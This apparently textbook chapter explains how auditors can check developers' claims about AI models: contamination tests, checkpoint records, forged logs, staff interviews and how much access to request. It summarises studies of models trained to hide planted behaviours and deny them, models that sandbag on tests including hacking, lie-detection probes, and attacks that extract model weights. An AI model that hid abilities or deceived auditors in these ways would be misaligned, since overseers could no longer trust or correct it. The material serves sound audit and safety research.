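An auditor can also use chance as the baseline when checking whether a test set leaked into the training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black-Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) compares the probability a model assigns to the test questions in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in random orders. If the published order is arbitrary and the model has never seen the test, there is a one in 100 chance that it will assign the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random ones.

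All these methods are better at refuting an owner's denial than at confirming it. At the 1% setting, the test by Niu and colleagues misses more than four-fifths of the scientific papers that the developer used, so passing it is very weak evidence that a denial is true. To confirm a denial, an auditor needs a record of the training itself.

### Checking a training record against checkpoints

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose that the owner give the auditor these checkpoints along with the data, the code and the order in which training used the examples. The auditor could check the record by repeating the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. The proposal is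 cheaper:

1. Before training, the owner calculates a hash of the dataset, which determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing even one example would produce a completely different order, so the owner cannot look for a second dataset that fits the same record.
2. The auditor takes about 1% of the examples from each stretch between two checkpoints and tests whether the model's memory of them jumps at the right checkpoint.
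3. The auditor measures how far the weights moved in each stretch, then retrains the suspicious stretches and some random ones.

The memory test relies on the model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text. The memorisation of an example is

(average loss on texts held out of training) − (loss on the example).

If the average loss on the held-out texts stays at 3.2 while the loss on an example falls from 3.2 to 2.9 between two checkpoints, the example's memorisation has risen from 0 to 0.3. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation typically peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trains on an example, then fades. Excluding any retraining, the checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training.

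The team simulated several kinds of cheating on GPT-2, a small language model, with a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 training steps.

| What the owner does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Joins the start of one training run to the end of another, to hide the data from the second run's start | The weights jump at the join, and later checkpoints show no memory of the earlier data |
| Invents checkpoints in between to smooth out the jump | The invented checkpoints show no memory of the data listed for them |
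| Lists data that it never used | Too many of the listed examples show little memorisation |
| Trains on extra data without listing it | The weights move too far, and retraining gives a different result |

The memory test cannot detect unlisted data, because the auditor does not know which examples to test. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could add a modest amount of data in a few places undetected. Their method therefore cannot yet detect copyright violations or planted backdoors. If the developer had added a few hacking manuals without listing them, its record would probably pass. The method also does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because the data does not exist before training starts.

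An earlier idea, proof of learning, used similar records to show that someone had done the work of training a model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) found ways to fake these records and concluded that nobody can build a provably secure check without a better theory of how deep learning works. Choi and colleagues say their tests catch all practical attacks published at the time, but do not claim to have proved them secure.

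### Catching a forged record

The auditor can retrain a single step to catch the kind of forgery that Thudi and colleagues describe. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the batch in the record and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The auditor must allow for rounding differences, as it does when replaying a service's answers, and a forger can try to keep any discrepancies within that allowance.

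Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested this kind of forgery on four small models. When they replaced a whole batch, the forged step was usually at least 10,000 times further from the recorded checkpoint than an honest repetition. With the least precise number format, it was still about 100 times further. With that same format, replacing only one example in a batch of 100 was much harder to detect, and the error was sometimes no larger than ordinary rounding. This case matters most for deletion requests, because people usually ask a company to delete only their own data. But the forger would have to succeed at every step that used the example, and the results varied widely from step to step.

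How much difference an auditor should allow also depends on the hardware. In one experiment, honest repetitions differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics processor, but by up to 10⁻⁶ on another type. An auditor who allowed only the smaller difference would reject an honest record from the other processor. When Suliman and colleagues used the same hardware and software and turned off an automatic speed adjustment, the repetitions matched exactly. An auditor who can arrange these conditions can require an exact match, which known forging methods do not produce.

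Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason to expect that forgeries will look odd. They prove, for simple models and some more general ones, that the volume of data that would forge a step within an error of ε shrinks at least as fast as

ε^((d − r)/2).

Here d is the number of values in a data point, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data hardly affects the gradient. If d − r is 20, making the allowance ten times smaller makes this bound ten billion times smaller. A forger would have to use very unusual data, which the auditor could look for with statistical tests. The result means an owner is unlikely to come across such data by chance, but a forger searches for it deliberately.

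Cryptographers are working on zero-knowledge proofs that a provider trained a model on an approved dataset, as in *ZKPROV* (2025), or removed data from a model, as in *zkUnlearner* (2025). However, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) warns against treating its certificate of training as a broader guarantee of a model's origins.

The lender's case is easier because a credit model may take only minutes to train. The auditor can rerun the lender's code on the complete dataset, with the same random numbers, and compare the final weights with the committed ones. This also checks the code, which the auditor might otherwise only read.

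### Logs that are hard to rewrite

An owner that keeps its own logs can delete a failed test before the auditor arrives. To make this harder, each log entry can include a hash of the entry before it, and the owner can send the latest hash to the auditor every day. If the owner deletes a failed test from March, the hashes of all later entries change and no longer match the ones the auditor has.

This protects only what the owner wrote down. An owner can leave a failed test out of the log from the start or run it on a machine that keeps no log. The auditor can look for such gaps in other people's records, such as invoices from contractors and bills from the company that rents out the computers. If the log lists tests that took 200 hours of computing and the bill shows 900, the auditor can ask the owner to account for the other 700, though the bill cannot show what the owner did in those hours.

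### Interviewing staff separately

Staff may know about tests and objections that nobody recorded or that the owner left out of the files it handed over. For instance, Facebook's data scientists knew about the problem with angry reactions in the news feed long before the public did. After an incident such as the Hugging Face breach, records and staff may be the auditor's main sources.

The auditor should interview people one at a time, without their managers, and before they can compare answers. It should ask everyone the same specific questions: which tests failed in the month before release, who saw the results, who objected and who decided to release the model. It should show people documents only after hearing what they remember, because otherwise they may repeat what they have just read. Former staff are also worth interviewing, since they have less to lose by contradicting the company.

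Five people may give the same account because the owner coached them. An account is better evidence if it includes a detail that appears in none of the documents and that the auditor then confirms elsewhere. For example, an analyst at the lender might remember a test in which women did badly and say that she emailed the chart to her manager. The auditor can ask for the email and rerun the test on the committed weights. Contradictions between staff are also useful, but they may come from poor memory rather than lying.

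### What to check at the lender

Suppose the lender says that it trained its model on every application from 2019 to 2023, left out the applicant's sex, removed the data of customers who asked it to, found no gap when it tested the model itself, and had its risk committee approve the release.

| Record from the lender | What the auditor checks it against |
|---|---|
| Training data | The number of applications the lender reported to its regulator for those years; letters that a sample of applicants kept, including refusals |
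| Code and list of input features | A complete retraining, which should reproduce the committed weights |
| List of deleted customers | Customers' own copies of their requests; a search of the training data for their loan numbers; the date of the next retraining |
| Results of internal fairness tests | Hashes the lender sent at the time; bills for computing; the same tests rerun on the committed weights |
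| Log of past decisions | Applicants' letters; gaps in the application numbers; the decisions the committed weights give for the same applications |
| Minutes of the committee's approval | Emails and earlier drafts; separate interviews with committee members and the analysts who ran the tests |

If the lender reported 48,000 applications to its regulator and the training data contains 41,000, the missing 7,000 may be duplicates or withdrawn applications, but they may also be mostly applications from women whom the lender refused. The auditor should ask for the rule that excluded them, apply it to all 48,000 and check whether it removes the same 7,000.

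## Choosing how much access to ask for

An owner that refuses to give an auditor access to its model's internals may still allow more queries. For some claims, extra queries work as well as deeper access, but for others no number of queries would help. Researchers can find out which claims need deeper access by building models with hidden properties they already know, giving an auditor different amounts of access, and scoring its answers.

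Goyal and colleagues varied how much of the model the auditor sees, how many queries it can send, and how much computing power it has. Their simulated auditor is a probe that learns the audit task from examples with known answers, and a larger probe represents more computing power. They trained probes for every combination of the three resources and looked for combinations that scored equally well. For example, if a probe with 100 queries and the activations of one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) scores as well as a probe with 1,000 queries and no activations, an auditor could accept 900 more queries in place of the activations.

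This experiment requires full access, so an auditor cannot run it on the model in dispute and has to rely on results from other models. Those results differ sharply from task to task.

### When more queries are enough

To study claims like the lender's, Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with different demographic parity gaps. Each classifier made yes-or-no decisions from five numbers, one of which stood for the applicant's group. The probe estimated the gap of a previously unseen classifier using between 4 and 100 of that classifier's decisions.

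For all but the smallest probes, going from 4 decisions to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, while access to the logits and all the hidden layers cut it by only 1 to 3 points. The small benefit from added access makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and anyone who can query the model can see those outputs.

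The benefit of a larger probe is less relevant to real audits. The probe had to learn from examples how to calculate a gap from a summary of the queries, while an auditor can just count the approvals, which takes almost no computing power.

An auditor can also estimate roughly how many extra queries would reduce its error as much as fuller access would. Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of men and 48% of women, and the auditor sends it 100 applications, half from each group. If the auditor estimates the gap by counting approvals, it will be off by about 8 points on average. In the experiment, full access typically reduced the error by about 2 points. Counting approvals on about 80 more applications would give the same improvement, and a credit model can process those in a moment. An auditor who only needs a more precise figure should therefore not use its bargaining power to get access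 to the model's internals.

### When no number of queries is enough

More queries improve an estimate only if the answers are genuine. In their second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated an owner who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained another 1,500 small classifiers. For each false response, they picked an input that the classifier put in the other class with about the same confidence, and that otherwise resembled the original as closely as possible. The probe then had to classify each response as genuine or false.

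Probes given only the decisions had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries. An auditor who doesn't already know the model cannot tell whether "approved" is the right answer to an application, because any application could receive it. Adding the logit raised the average AUROC by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, perhaps because it keeps details of the input that later layers discard. Using more than about 100 queries per model made little difference.

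Together these gains bring the average to about 0.69, which is still too low to identify individual false answers. If the probe's scores for honest and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of honest answers would catch about 17% of false ones. If the lender changed 14 of 400 answers, the auditor would flag two or three of those and about 19 honest answers. The average includes probes trained on a single query per model, which did little better than guessing, so a well-equipped auditor should do better.

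A careless owner is much easier to catch. In a variation, the team chose the most similar input with the opposite decision, ignoring the classifier's confidence. These inputs usually lay near the cut-off, so their logits were close to zero, and the logit alone was enough to detect the false responses almost every time.

A more thorough owner could be harder to catch than any in the experiment. The false responses all came with genuine logits and activations, which the same classifier had computed for another input. An owner could instead supply numbers that the classifier never computed. For instance, the lender could run a woman's application through a second, fairer model and hand over that model's decision, logit and activations. These would all fit the application, so a probe that looks for mismatches might find none. Goyal and colleagues argue that faking many layers of activations is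 harder than flipping a decision, and that an auditor would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to detect the fakes, but they did not test either claim. Their classifiers were also tiny, with 56 artificial neurons in three hidden layers, and worked on invented data.

The experiment's figures apply only to an auditor who receives the internal numbers from the owner. An auditor with the committed weights doesn't need a probe for this, because it can replay the queries itself.

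### How far more examples can replace internals in detecting lies

For their third experiment, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. Each model had judged whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes after being told to deceive. The probe had to detect the lies from the question and the reply, without the instruction. It learned from 100 to 3,000 transcripts labelled as honest or lying.

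On average, a probe given 100 transcripts and one hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than a probe given 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer (0.90). With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the AUROC was 0.98. The layer used was the one nearest the output. Each additional layer farther from the output raised the AUROC by 0.01 or less, and making the probe 25 times larger raised it by at most 0.035.

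These averages hide large differences between the models. The table gives the AUROC of the largest probes.

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, text and log-probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

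With Mistral and Gemma, extra transcripts fully made up for the missing layer, but with Qwen they fell far short. Goyal and colleagues therefore warn that an access rule that suits one model may not suit another.

The experiment probably also makes internals look more useful than they are for this kind of lie. The probe received only a compressed count of the words and word pieces in each reply, without their order. But the lies were false answers to simple questions, such as whether Bishkek is a city, so an auditor could catch most of them by looking up the facts.

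Access to a model's internals matters more when the text does not reveal the lie, but the probes did much worse in those cases. The team tested the same probes on three new kinds of lie, in which the model denied knowing the answer to a hazardous question, picked a different answer from the one it normally gave, or misdescribed its own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to an average of 0.67 on the new ones. When the model picked a different answer, the probes did no better than guessing on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47).

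More transcripts or greater access sometimes made probes worse at detecting lies. With full access, increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 lowered the average AUROC on new kinds of lie from about 0.70 to 0.67. When the model picked a different answer, probes that also saw hidden layers did slightly worse than probes limited to text and log-probabilities. The probes may have learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie, and models that lie for other reasons may not show the same signs.

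An auditor checking the developer's claim faces the same difficulty. It wants to know whether the model is hiding an ability to hack, but has no labelled examples of this model lying about hacking. Training its probe on thousands of lies about cities and chemical elements may only make the probe better at detecting lies about those subjects.

Computing power was not a serious constraint in this task. Running all 5,432 Llama transcripts through the model to record its activations took 1.2 hours of processor time in total across two graphics processors. If the owner had offered an auditor more computing power instead of access, it would have made little difference.

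### Looking for a behaviour that nobody has described

Sometimes an auditor suspects that something is wrong with a model but doesn't know what. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to test such audits. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 planted behaviours. One model flatters every user, for example, and another quietly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. The researchers planted each behaviour using example conversations in some models and documents describing it in others. They then trained the models, some more thoroughly than others, not to admit to the behaviour.

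The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. The agent questioned a model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The team ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. Three black-box tools let it write the beginning of the model's reply, have the model write the user's message, or have the model continue raw text outside any conversation. Success stayed at about 35% with these tools until the team added a second AI model, which wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time for the tool and returned all the results. Success then rose to 51.6% with written beginnings, 53.2% with user messages and 58.0% with raw text.

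Five white-box tools, which read or altered the model's activations, gave mixed results. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and been trained less thoroughly to deny it. On these models, average success rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models trained more thoroughly to deny their behaviour, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads.

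On models that had learned from example conversations and had the more thorough training in denial, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

The best tool also depended on the behaviour. With a model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 audits by chat, in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour, but when the agent had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to the behaviour in at least 14 of 16 audits for two versions of the model.

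Sheshadri and colleagues therefore give an auditor good reason to ask for more varied queries before it asks for activations. But all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent was not penalised for wrong guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often it would accuse a model with no planted behaviour. They also note that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a fault that arises by itself. The agent had no tool for fine-tuning the models.

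Agents also made poor use of the tools they had. The agent never used the plain tool for continuing raw text in two-thirds of the audits that offered it. More capable auditors may get more out of both kinds of tool. In an earlier contest that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective. Goyal and colleagues cite the same contest as evidence for deeper access, because a team with the weights and training data succeeded and a team limited to queries did not. The contest does not show whether the first team succeeded because of the weights or the data.

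### Whether a public interface offers these tools

The best black-box tools in *AuditBench* need more access than an ordinary customer may have. Sheshadri and colleagues compare only the basic chat tools to what most commercial interfaces offer. An auditor can write the beginning of the model's reply only if the interface accepts an unfinished one. In a normal chat, the owner's software also puts markers around each message to show the model who is speaking. The auditor has to change or remove these markers to have the model write the user's message or continue raw text.

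An auditor with the weights can do all of this on its own machine. One with a customer account should check which options the service allows before planning an audit around the 58.0% figure, and ask the owner to switch on any that are missing. The owner can do this without sharing weights, activations or logits.

However, if the auditor is the only one who can send raw text, the owner can easily recognise its requests, and the auditor cannot check the answers against the public service. The auditor can still use what it learns to write ordinary chat messages and see whether the behaviour appears in the replies. In the example of favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers, the auditor could open a customer account, claim to work at Anthropic, and ask for feedback.

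### Models that hide an ability

Varied queries work when the behaviour appears for anyone who finds the right situation. An auditor may find no such situation if the model sandbags, meaning that it does worse on a test than it can. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at AISI that tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

One team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, had learned to sandbag by performing like a weaker model on some tests. The other three did not sandbag, though two had odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models. They had the weights from the start, but in the first phase they were not allowed to train the models or use gradients. They had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts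 and run activation probes. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models.

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. In the first phase, they accused all three honest models and concluded that Cedar, a sandbagger, was the only one fit for release. In the second, fine-tuning led them to correct their verdicts on Cedar and one honest model, but they also withdrew their correct verdict on Oak, which was hiding its skill at hacking exercises.

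| Method | Access it needs | What it found in the sandbaggers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers | Outputs | Nothing suspicious in Cedar; moderate signs in Oak | Frequent, even for a copy of a model the auditors knew to be honest |
| Prompts meant to raise scores | Queries | An 8-point gain for Oak on hacking exercises; little for Cedar | Honest models often gained as much, even from irrelevant prompts |
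| Deception probes | Activations | High scores for Cedar on many tests; nothing usable for Oak | Harmless habits such as double negatives set them off |
| Fine-tuning on one correct answer | Weights and training | Full performance restored in both, though for Oak only after the contest | Some honest models improved too, one by 10 points on science questions |

Black-box methods did fairly well in an earlier trial with simpler models, where they caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged none of the honest models. They failed in the main contest because the sandbaggers' mistakes looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes, and the honest models' harmless habits looked suspicious. More queries would mostly have given the auditors more of the same misleading evidence.

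Cedar's high probe scores were closer to the truth than the auditors' conclusion. The auditors saw the scores but didn't trust them enough to act on them. After the contest, Taylor and colleagues found that Cedar's scores were clearly higher than those of the model it had been made from, but the rules had kept the auditors from learning which model that was. In a real case, an auditor could ask the owner for earlier versions of the model and run the same probe on them. A jump in the scores between two versions would be more convincing than a high score alone, if the auditor checks the earlier versions against the training record.

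### Restoring an ability and proving that the model hid it

Fine-tuning was the most useful method in the contest. For each test, the auditors took one task that was hard for the model, trained the model on a stronger model's correct solution, and measured its score on the whole test. They used a single example because they expected it to restore a hidden ability without teaching much to a model with no hidden ability.

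Honest models sometimes improved too, even though they had no hidden ability to reveal. In one test, models played noughts and crosses against an opponent that always replied to the same moves in the same way. After seeing one good game, a model could copy its moves every time, and honest models improved to near-perfect scores. The auditors ran out of time before they could try this on Oak. Its score on the hacking exercises would have risen by about 35 points, but its hidden ability accounted for only 13 of them.

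If the training revealed the ability rather than taught it, the developer's claim is false whether the model was sandbagging or just performed badly. To accuse the developer of training the model to hide the ability, the auditor would need further evidence, such as training records or testimony from staff.

To reveal sandbagging, the fine-tuning has to be on the right task. When the auditors fine-tuned Cedar on one test, its scores on most of the others rose too, because Cedar was sandbagging broadly. Oak was sandbagging only on hacking exercises, and training it on other tests did not reveal this. Training the models not to refuse requests did not restore the lost performance in either one. An auditor allowed to fine-tune the developer's model only on harmless tasks could therefore miss the ability it is looking for.

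With only two sandbaggers, the contest can't show how often fine-tuning works. A procedure that restores a hidden ability only a quarter of the time would still succeed with both about 6% of the time. Taylor and colleagues caution that models trained directly to do badly may be easier to restore than models that choose to do badly for their own reasons. But if an owner deliberately hid a model's abilities, that model would probably be much like the ones in the contest.

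### A rule for choosing

*AuditBench* and the sandbagging contest tested different behaviours and different white-box tools, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on the value of deeper access. The planted behaviours in *AuditBench* appeared whenever a user created the right situation, so a wide search with black-box tools could find them. The sandbagging models underperformed under nearly every prompt the auditors tried. The white-box tools in *AuditBench* only let the agent read or nudge activations, while the most useful tool in the contest was fine-tuning. In both projects, reading activations helped with some models and misled the auditor about others.

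Before it negotiates, the auditor can ask what it would still not know after a million more queries. If it only needs a more precise estimate, as with the lender's approval gap, it should ask for more queries. If it doesn't know which behaviour to look for, it should ask for more varied queries and control over the format of the conversation. Neither will help if the owner may be changing the answers, and the auditor then needs the committed weights or a second source of answers that the owner cannot control. If the model itself may be performing below its ability, the auditor needs to fine-tune it on the task being tested.

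Suppose the lender refuses to hand over its weights and offers the activations of the last hidden layer instead. The auditor should turn this down, because the activations would hardly improve its estimate of the gap and the lender could invent them. The auditor would do better to ask for 4,000 queries instead of 400 and to compare some of the answers with decisions from the public service.

The developer might offer unlimited queries instead of fine-tuning access. Suppose the auditor starts with a 50% probability that the model has a hidden ability, and that no prompt would reveal the ability if it existed. The probability stays at 50% no matter how many prompts the auditor tries, because a model without the ability would give the same results. If fine-tuning also fails to bring out the ability, that can lower the probability sharply, so unlimited queries can't make up for the loss of fine-tuning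 access.

If the developer still refuses, the auditor can test only the narrower claim that people with ordinary accounts could not get a working attack out of the model in a stated number of attempts.

Activations are worth asking for when the auditor has a specific use for them and a way to check the results. An auditor who wants to run a lie detector should ask for activations from the hidden layer nearest the output, and for examples of several kinds of lie. The auditor should also test the detector on a kind of lie left out of its training. If the score falls as far as it did in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues, the auditor should not rely on the absence of a flagged lie as evidence of honesty.

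The auditor should also negotiate for time. The contest allowed 240 person-hours for five models, or 48 hours each, which was not enough to run the one test that would have exposed Oak. When a claim is about hacking, the auditor should first fine-tune the model on hacking exercises, then spend the remaining time reading its answers.

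## The security and trade-secret objections

An owner may have good reasons to refuse an auditor's requests. Weights are valuable and easy to copy, training methods are trade secrets, and training data often contains personal information. But these reasons do not apply equally to every kind of access, and some also apply to what owners already give their customers.

### Stolen weights

A company cannot recall stolen weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the owner's filters, account checks or logs, and a little fine-tuning can undo the training that made it refuse harmful requests. If the developer's model could carry out a serious cyberattack after all, a leak during the audit could cause the harm the audit was meant to prevent.

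In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of its language model LLaMA, and the full weights leaked onto BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study for the British defence and security think tank the Royal United Services Institute, describes the leak. It also describes WormGPT, a tool criminals use for phishing and malware, whose creator claimed to have made it by fine-tuning a freely available model on malware data.

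An auditor with access to several developers' models would also be an attractive target for hackers. In August 2025, Google reported that attackers had stolen a chatbot's access tokens and used them to take large amounts of data from the Salesforce customer databases that companies had connected to it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, warn that hostile states may try to steal models during remote evaluations.

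The LLaMA leak is strong evidence against sending weights to outsiders but much weaker evidence against hosted white-box access, because the outside researchers to whom Meta gave access had files they could pass on. It is the only incident Hurel and colleagues use to illustrate the risks in which access for outside researchers led to a leak. They acknowledge that some of the threats they list are hypothetical. Google supported their project, and AI companies took part in the project's workshops.

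Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft as high when an evaluator can read a model's internals and medium when the evaluator can only send queries. They consider permission to change the weights the riskiest kind of access overall, because an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. An auditor who fine-tunes a separate copy on a guarded machine cannot alter the model that customers use.

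The auditor could still misuse the copy. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could get help with a real cyberattack from a version of the model that never refuses. The owner can log what evaluators do with such a version, but would then also see how the auditor tests.

### What output probabilities revealed about OpenAI's models

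An auditor may be able to work out some of the weights without receiving them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this with OpenAI's models through the interface OpenAI sold to customers. OpenAI gave permission in advance and confirmed the results.

The last layer of a language model turns a list of activations into a logit for each entry in the model's vocabulary. The length of the list, called the hidden size, gives a rough idea of the model's size, and many companies keep it secret. The list is much shorter than the vocabulary. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, for example, 4,096 activations produce 32,000 logits, so the logits cannot vary independently.

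Suppose a toy model has a single activation, a, and gives three words the logits a, 2a and −a. For every prompt, the second logit is twice the first and the third is the negative of the first. An outsider who notices this pattern learns that the hidden size is one and that the last layer's weights are in the ratio 1 to 2 to −1, but cannot tell whether the weights are 1, 2 and −1 or 10, 20 and −10.

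Carlini and colleagues found the hidden size of five OpenAI models. For two of them, they also recovered the whole last layer almost exactly, apart from an ambiguity like the one in the toy model.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
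| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Found but not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Found but not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked the team not to publish the hidden sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack was about ten times cheaper when customers could both see log-probabilities and adjust the chances of particular words, so the team suggested, among other defences, forbidding both in the same query. A slower version of the attack worked without log-probabilities, so hiding them would not have been enough.

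Carlini and colleagues recovered only a small part of each model. In the LLaMA model above, the last layer holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the total. They saw no obvious way to recover layers beyond the last one and no immediate practical consequences of knowing it. Their results therefore give an owner little reason to deny an auditor all log-probabilities. To estimate the chance of a rare answer, an auditor needs log-probabilities only for the words in that answer, so the owner can withhold them for the rest of the vocabulary.

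### How gradients and explanations can give a model away

A single gradient can reveal all of a simple model's secret weights. In the toy credit model, the gradient of the score with respect to income, debt and sex is 2, −2 and −1, which are the model's weights.

In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) tested how far this problem extends to larger models. They trained image classifiers and imagined a company that explains each decision by showing the gradient. With the simplest classifier of handwritten digits, one gradient query revealed as much as 784 ordinary queries. With a small neural network for the same task, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 ordinary ones. For two larger networks that classified photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold.

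The team also proved a result for networks with a single hidden layer. If the layer has h artificial neurons and their weights meet certain conditions, the number of gradient queries needed to rebuild the network grows roughly in proportion to

h × log h,

however many inputs the network has. Some explanation tools average the gradients of several slightly altered images to get a clearer picture, but this barely slowed the copying. Milli and colleagues did not test a commercial service or a language model.

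An owner cannot judge how sensitive a disclosure is by whether it includes weights. Disclosing 131 million weights from a language model's last layer may do little harm, while a single gradient, which contains no weights as such, can expose an entire credit model. An auditor can reduce the risk by calculating gradients on a secure machine and taking away only the finding, such as a prompt that makes the model fail.

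Explanations written for customers can have the same effect. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations to copy models or expose personal data. One attack used explanations that tell people what change would have reversed a decision, such as a higher income. With 1,000 queries, it produced a copy that agreed with the original model about 93% of the time. Another attack recovered some models exactly. But LIME and SHAP explanations of individual pixels contained too little information to help copy an image classifier. They concluded that no type of explanation is always unsafe and no defence always works.

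A lender that explains its decisions to every applicant has a weak case for withholding gradients from an auditor to protect its model, since those explanations can also reveal information about the model. Offering the auditor SHAP rankings instead carries some of the same risk, and the lender can manipulate the rankings.

### Copying a model by training on its answers

A competitor can also copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, a method called distillation. In 2025, OpenAI said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used automated queries to distill OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues point out that OpenAI alleged misuse of its customer interface, not a break-in.

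Any customer can attempt distillation, so refusing an auditor access to the weights does not prevent it. The objection is stronger when the auditor asks for material that customers never see. Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the model's raw written reasoning and versions with fewer safeguards, and Hurel and colleagues list raw reasoning among the data that could help someone copy a model.

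Most audits would produce too little text to build a copy from scratch. In one of the studies that Oksuz and colleagues reviewed, copying a classifier of small photographs to 81% accuracy took 20 million ordinary queries, or 2.5 million with gradients, while an audit of a lender might use 4,000. But a competitor that already has a good language model could benefit from far fewer examples, especially if they include reasoning. The owner can limit how many transcripts the auditor takes away and forbid anyone to train on them.

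### Training methods and auditors who work for rivals

Knowing how to build a model could help a rival for several generations, whereas newer models will soon surpass one whose weights were stolen. This knowledge includes the mixture of training data and the methods that teach a model to follow instructions. Hurel and colleagues consider access to training data a greater risk in this respect than access to the weights. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, alleging that he had taken information about the hardware and software behind Google's AI data centres.

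An auditor may also reveal secrets without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. For example, an auditor might learn that a developer fixed a weakness in its model by adding a certain kind of data, then find the same weakness at a rival and ask whether the rival has tried such data. That question would reveal the first developer's fix, and security checks on entry could not prevent it.

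Owners already accept a similar risk of leaks from their own staff, who know the training methods and may leave for rivals. If 500 employees know how a developer trains its models, showing five auditors adds only 1% to the number of people who could leak the methods. Auditors also see only part of the work, often for a few days, and one who sold a secret could lose every other client.

But an employee who leaves usually joins one rival, while an auditor may visit all of them in the same year. The owner chooses its employees and can dismiss them, but it may have no say over an auditor appointed by a regulator. Employees also tend to work on the owner's machines, under its monitoring. The comparison with employees therefore supports giving auditors access on the same terms as staff, but not sending them files to keep.

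Owners also share some of this information with contractors. One of Anthropic's contractors left a folder open to the public that listed the websites its workers could use when helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. Business Insider, which reported this, found no evidence that anyone had misused the list.

Other industries let outsiders examine valuable secrets. Tlaie and Farrell cite the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets auditors of the largest online platforms see source code and all the data relevant to the audit. Outside reviewers of high-risk medical devices in the EU often examine algorithms and training data. Charnock and colleagues recommend protections that other industries use, including confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and limits on what each person can see.

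These precedents show that companies can operate under close inspection, but they don't rule out leaks by inspectors. A confidentiality agreement can deter someone from selling a secret, but it does little to prevent hints that slip out unnoticed. An auditing firm can reduce that risk by assigning different people to rival developers, if it has enough qualified staff.

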